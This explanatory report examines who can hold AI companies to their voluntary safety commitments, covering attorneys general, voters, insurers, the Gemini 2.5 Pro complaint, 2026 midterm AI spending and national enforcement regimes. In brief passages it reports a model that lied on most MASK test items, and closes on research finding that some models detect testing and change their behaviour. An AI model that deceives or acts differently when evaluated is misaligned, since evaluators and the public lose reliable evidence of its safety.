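| State attorneys general | Political, if voters care | Yes, by subpoena | High | Strong | California sued OpenAI in 2026 |
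| Legislators | Political, if voters care | Through hearings | Can change the law | Can create one | UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a pledge in 2025 |
| Voters | Small for each person | Rarely | High in close elections | Almost none | Opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local votes in 2026 |
| Employees and whistleblowers | Mixed, as many own shares | Often before anyone else | Can resign or talk to the press | Some protection under SB 53 | OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator in 2024 |
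| Evaluators and auditors | Fees and reputation | As far as the company lets them | Low unless a law requires them | None of their own | SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025 |
| Insurers and investors | Insurers gain, investors may lose | If they ask before paying | Can refuse cover or money | Contracts | None found |
| Businesses harmed by AI | High after an incident | They see the damage | Some, as customers | Ordinary negligence law | Hugging Face told OpenAI about the July 2026 attack |
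| Unions | Mainly through jobs | Rarely | Votes, money and strikes | Labour contracts | Teachers' unions helped to fund a campaign group in 2026 |

State attorneys general are the best placed to enforce AI safety commitments. They can demand documents before filing a case and don't have to show that they lost money. But most are elected, so they have less reason to spend years on an AI case if voters lose interest.

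Employees may know about a skipped test on the day it happens, but they can't do much about it alone. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report dangers to the attorney general, which helps get the information to an official who can use it.

Insurers could also help enforce safety commitments. A liability insurer could refuse to cover a developer that skipped its promised tests, just as a fire insurer can refuse to cover a factory without sprinklers. In 2025, however, some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI losses from their policies. Investors may oppose compliance. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's argument that the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

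### How far companies have kept their pledges

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

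The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. Companies did worst on securing their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. They averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and eleven scored zero.

A company could score zero and still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some high scores are also doubtful. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made neither passed automatically. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they would probably have advertised that anyway. The study is therefore a rough measure of visible compliance and provides little evidence of the commitments'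 effect.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, because each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had not published one.

A company can publish a framework that contains little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. The researchers took their criteria from practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and accept that low scores may be natural in a field this new.

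The Midas Project, the advocacy group Gallagher writes for, looks for breaches of particular promises. Its clearest example comes from xAI, which in August 2025 published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. The company answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

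Anthropic's case is harder to deal with because the company changed its rules openly. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's existing policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the older policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. California can therefore hold the company to the less demanding of its two documents.

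### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the delay appeared to break several of Google's pledges.

In August, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of breaching paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, which asks companies to tell the public whether governments and other outsiders take part in their testing. Sixty parliamentarians from several parties had signed it, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne, according to TIME. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures. The letter asked Google to:

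- count a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for its safety reports
- name the outside testers of each model and say when they tested it

Google replied that it was meeting its Seoul commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But it confirmed that it had not given the institute access before the March release.

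Google had already published a longer report in late June, two months before the letter, though earlier criticism may have hastened it. The letter later gained more signatories, for a total of 63. Google is not known to have publicly promised to meet the three demands, and the parliamentarians had no British AI safety law to invoke. The episode shows that campaigners and legislators can base a specific complaint on an international pledge, though this one seems to have changed little.

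### Voters and the 2026 midterms

Americans mostly favour caution about AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast, 27 percent that the pace was about right and 8 percent that it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a September poll, half of voters said that AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

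These answers don't show whether people have heard of a broken promise or would punish one. Few respondents in the October poll thought either party was better at handling AI, which makes it harder for concern about AI to affect how people vote.

Candidates from both parties nevertheless campaigned on AI in the November midterms. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), they talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account, spending an estimated $60 million. It found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep using this message, so a high count serves its interests.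 It reports that the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, which have little to do with whether companies test their models as promised.

Several campaign groups spent a total of $72.3 million specifically on AI policy, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favour stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million of that.

| Campaign groups | Main backers | What they want | Results in November |
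|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one national law | Lost all three competitive races it picked |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a political liability | All of their targets lost |

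Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than AI money, since the same network did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates between them, nine of whom were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing toward Democrats.

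A primary election in New York avoids that problem because all the candidates were Democrats. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Neither network could therefore claim much from the result.

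In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both could be true, because a voter may care a great deal about data centres and still vote for their usual party. The ballot measures give the clearest evidence of voters acting on AI, but they concern land, water and electricity, so a company could lose one even if it had kept all its safety promises.

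The election could affect enforcement more through Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027 and will be able to issue subpoenas. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects Congress and state attorneys general to investigate the same issues in parallel, but notes that subpoenas are hard to enforce. Hashim expects a law requiring tests of the most powerful models early in 2027, though President Trump would have to sign it. The columnist Casey Newton is more doubtful, recalling in a column summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) that Congress never produced meaningful rules for social media after 2016, despite years of debate.

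Scrutiny may also make companies promise less. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises them, tells its readers to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that their commitments match what they tell Congress and state officials. Such advice should make promises more accurate, but probably also fewer and vaguer.

### Who gains from weaker commitments

People who stand to lose from strict AI rules are well placed to fight them. An investor with billions of dollars in AI companies knows which clause of a bill would delay a product and can afford to oppose it. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. The group wants a national law that would override state laws, which could remove the legal basis that SB 53 provides for enforcing safety commitments.

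Campaign spending can influence legislators even when it doesn't win elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's campaign groups get much of their leverage from legislators' fear of them, and that their election defeats have reduced that leverage. The same is probably true of AI campaign groups, but one of them, Leading the Future, still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

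The industry is also divided, as chemical companies were over the ozone layer. In Kennard's model, a firm supports a costly rule when the rule burdens its rivals much more. A developer that already spends heavily on safety tests might gain from a law requiring every developer to run them, which would give Anthropic a commercial reason to fund Public First. Anthropic's leaders may also believe in the rules. Either motive is consistent with the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

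Trump makes a similar argument about countries, opposing a slowdown because China would gain an advantage. This is a serious objection to a long pause that only American companies observe, but a much weaker one to publishing test results or reporting accidents, which hardly delay a model. The argument may also persuade fewer voters than politicians assume, since slightly under half of the respondents in the October poll rated competing with China as highly important.

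Some users want faster progress, including the subscribers who sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Only 8 percent of Americans think AI is moving too slowly, but they can easily tell when a company withholds a model. If nine in ten of them noticed this, while only one in ten of the 64 percent who want a slower pace noticed a broken safety promise, the smaller group would have slightly more influence in the simplified version of Dai's model (0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, against 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.064).

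### The United States, the EU, Britain and China

| | Strongest enforcer | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State attorneys general | Subpoena documents and sue | Congress could override state AI laws |
| European Union | The European Commission | Restrict models and fine companies | NGOs have no formal right to complain |
| United Kingdom | Parliament and the press | Embarrass a company | No law behind the Seoul pledges |
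| China | Government regulators | Block a model's release | Nobody outside the state can make them act |

The United States offers domestic groups the most ways to act. If a state attorney general isn't interested, campaigners can try another state, a congressional committee or a private lawsuit. The EU has stronger penalties but relies mainly on one regulator to impose them. In Britain, campaigners can easily get MPs to sign a letter but struggle to take the matter further. The AI Security Institute has expertise that MPs lack, but in the Gemini case it could not insist on testing the model before release.

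China needs separate treatment because its citizens can't vote the government out and its courts are not independent of the ruling party. The government did not sign the Seoul declaration between states, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

Chinese regulators have considerable power. Since 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risk. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised a state-backed industry alliance that they would assess safety before releasing models and keep testing them afterwards. Officials can hold companies to these written commitments, but outsiders can't easily check the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its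 models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published its findings.

Experts may be the nearest thing China has to a compliance constituency on AI safety. In September 2024 the scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined foreign colleagues in calling on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. A Chinese standards committee issued a draft emergency guide that December. The timing is consistent with officials listening to such experts, but the committee may have started work before the call. Because these experts rely on persuasion, they are unlikely to have much influence if the leadership decides that safety conflicts with growth or security.

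### Diffuse benefits and hidden breaches

Sceptics can reasonably doubt that any of these groups will enforce much. People rarely know that a safety measure has spared them a disaster, and each person's share of the benefit is small, while the company pays the full cost of delay. Breaches may also be hard for outsiders to notice, since a breach may be a test that engineers skipped or a warning that a manager ignored, whereas even under a dictatorship, prisoners' families usually know that someone is missing.

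Incidents are making the problem easier to see. The risk had been general, but the attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim with evidence on its own computers. The investigation that followed also revealed many incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed publicly. But waiting for incidents is a poor way to enforce a promise to prevent them, and it fails completely if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

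Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. OpenAI announced agreements with four such organisations in November. The evaluators can publish their findings, but both companies may redact some information. The companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, so evaluators who cause trouble could find it hard to get the same access again.

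Disclosure laws depend less on a company's goodwill. SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports go to officials, so they should help regulators and attorneys general much more than voters or NGOs.

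More disclosure may still not be enough. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that some recent models detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so even an evaluator with full access could get a misleading result. Rost compares only six systems of AI oversight, using one person's ratings, and accepts that weak institutions could explain some of the problems. But if models get better at recognising tests, a company could run every test it promised and publish the results honestly, and the public would still not know whether the model was safe.
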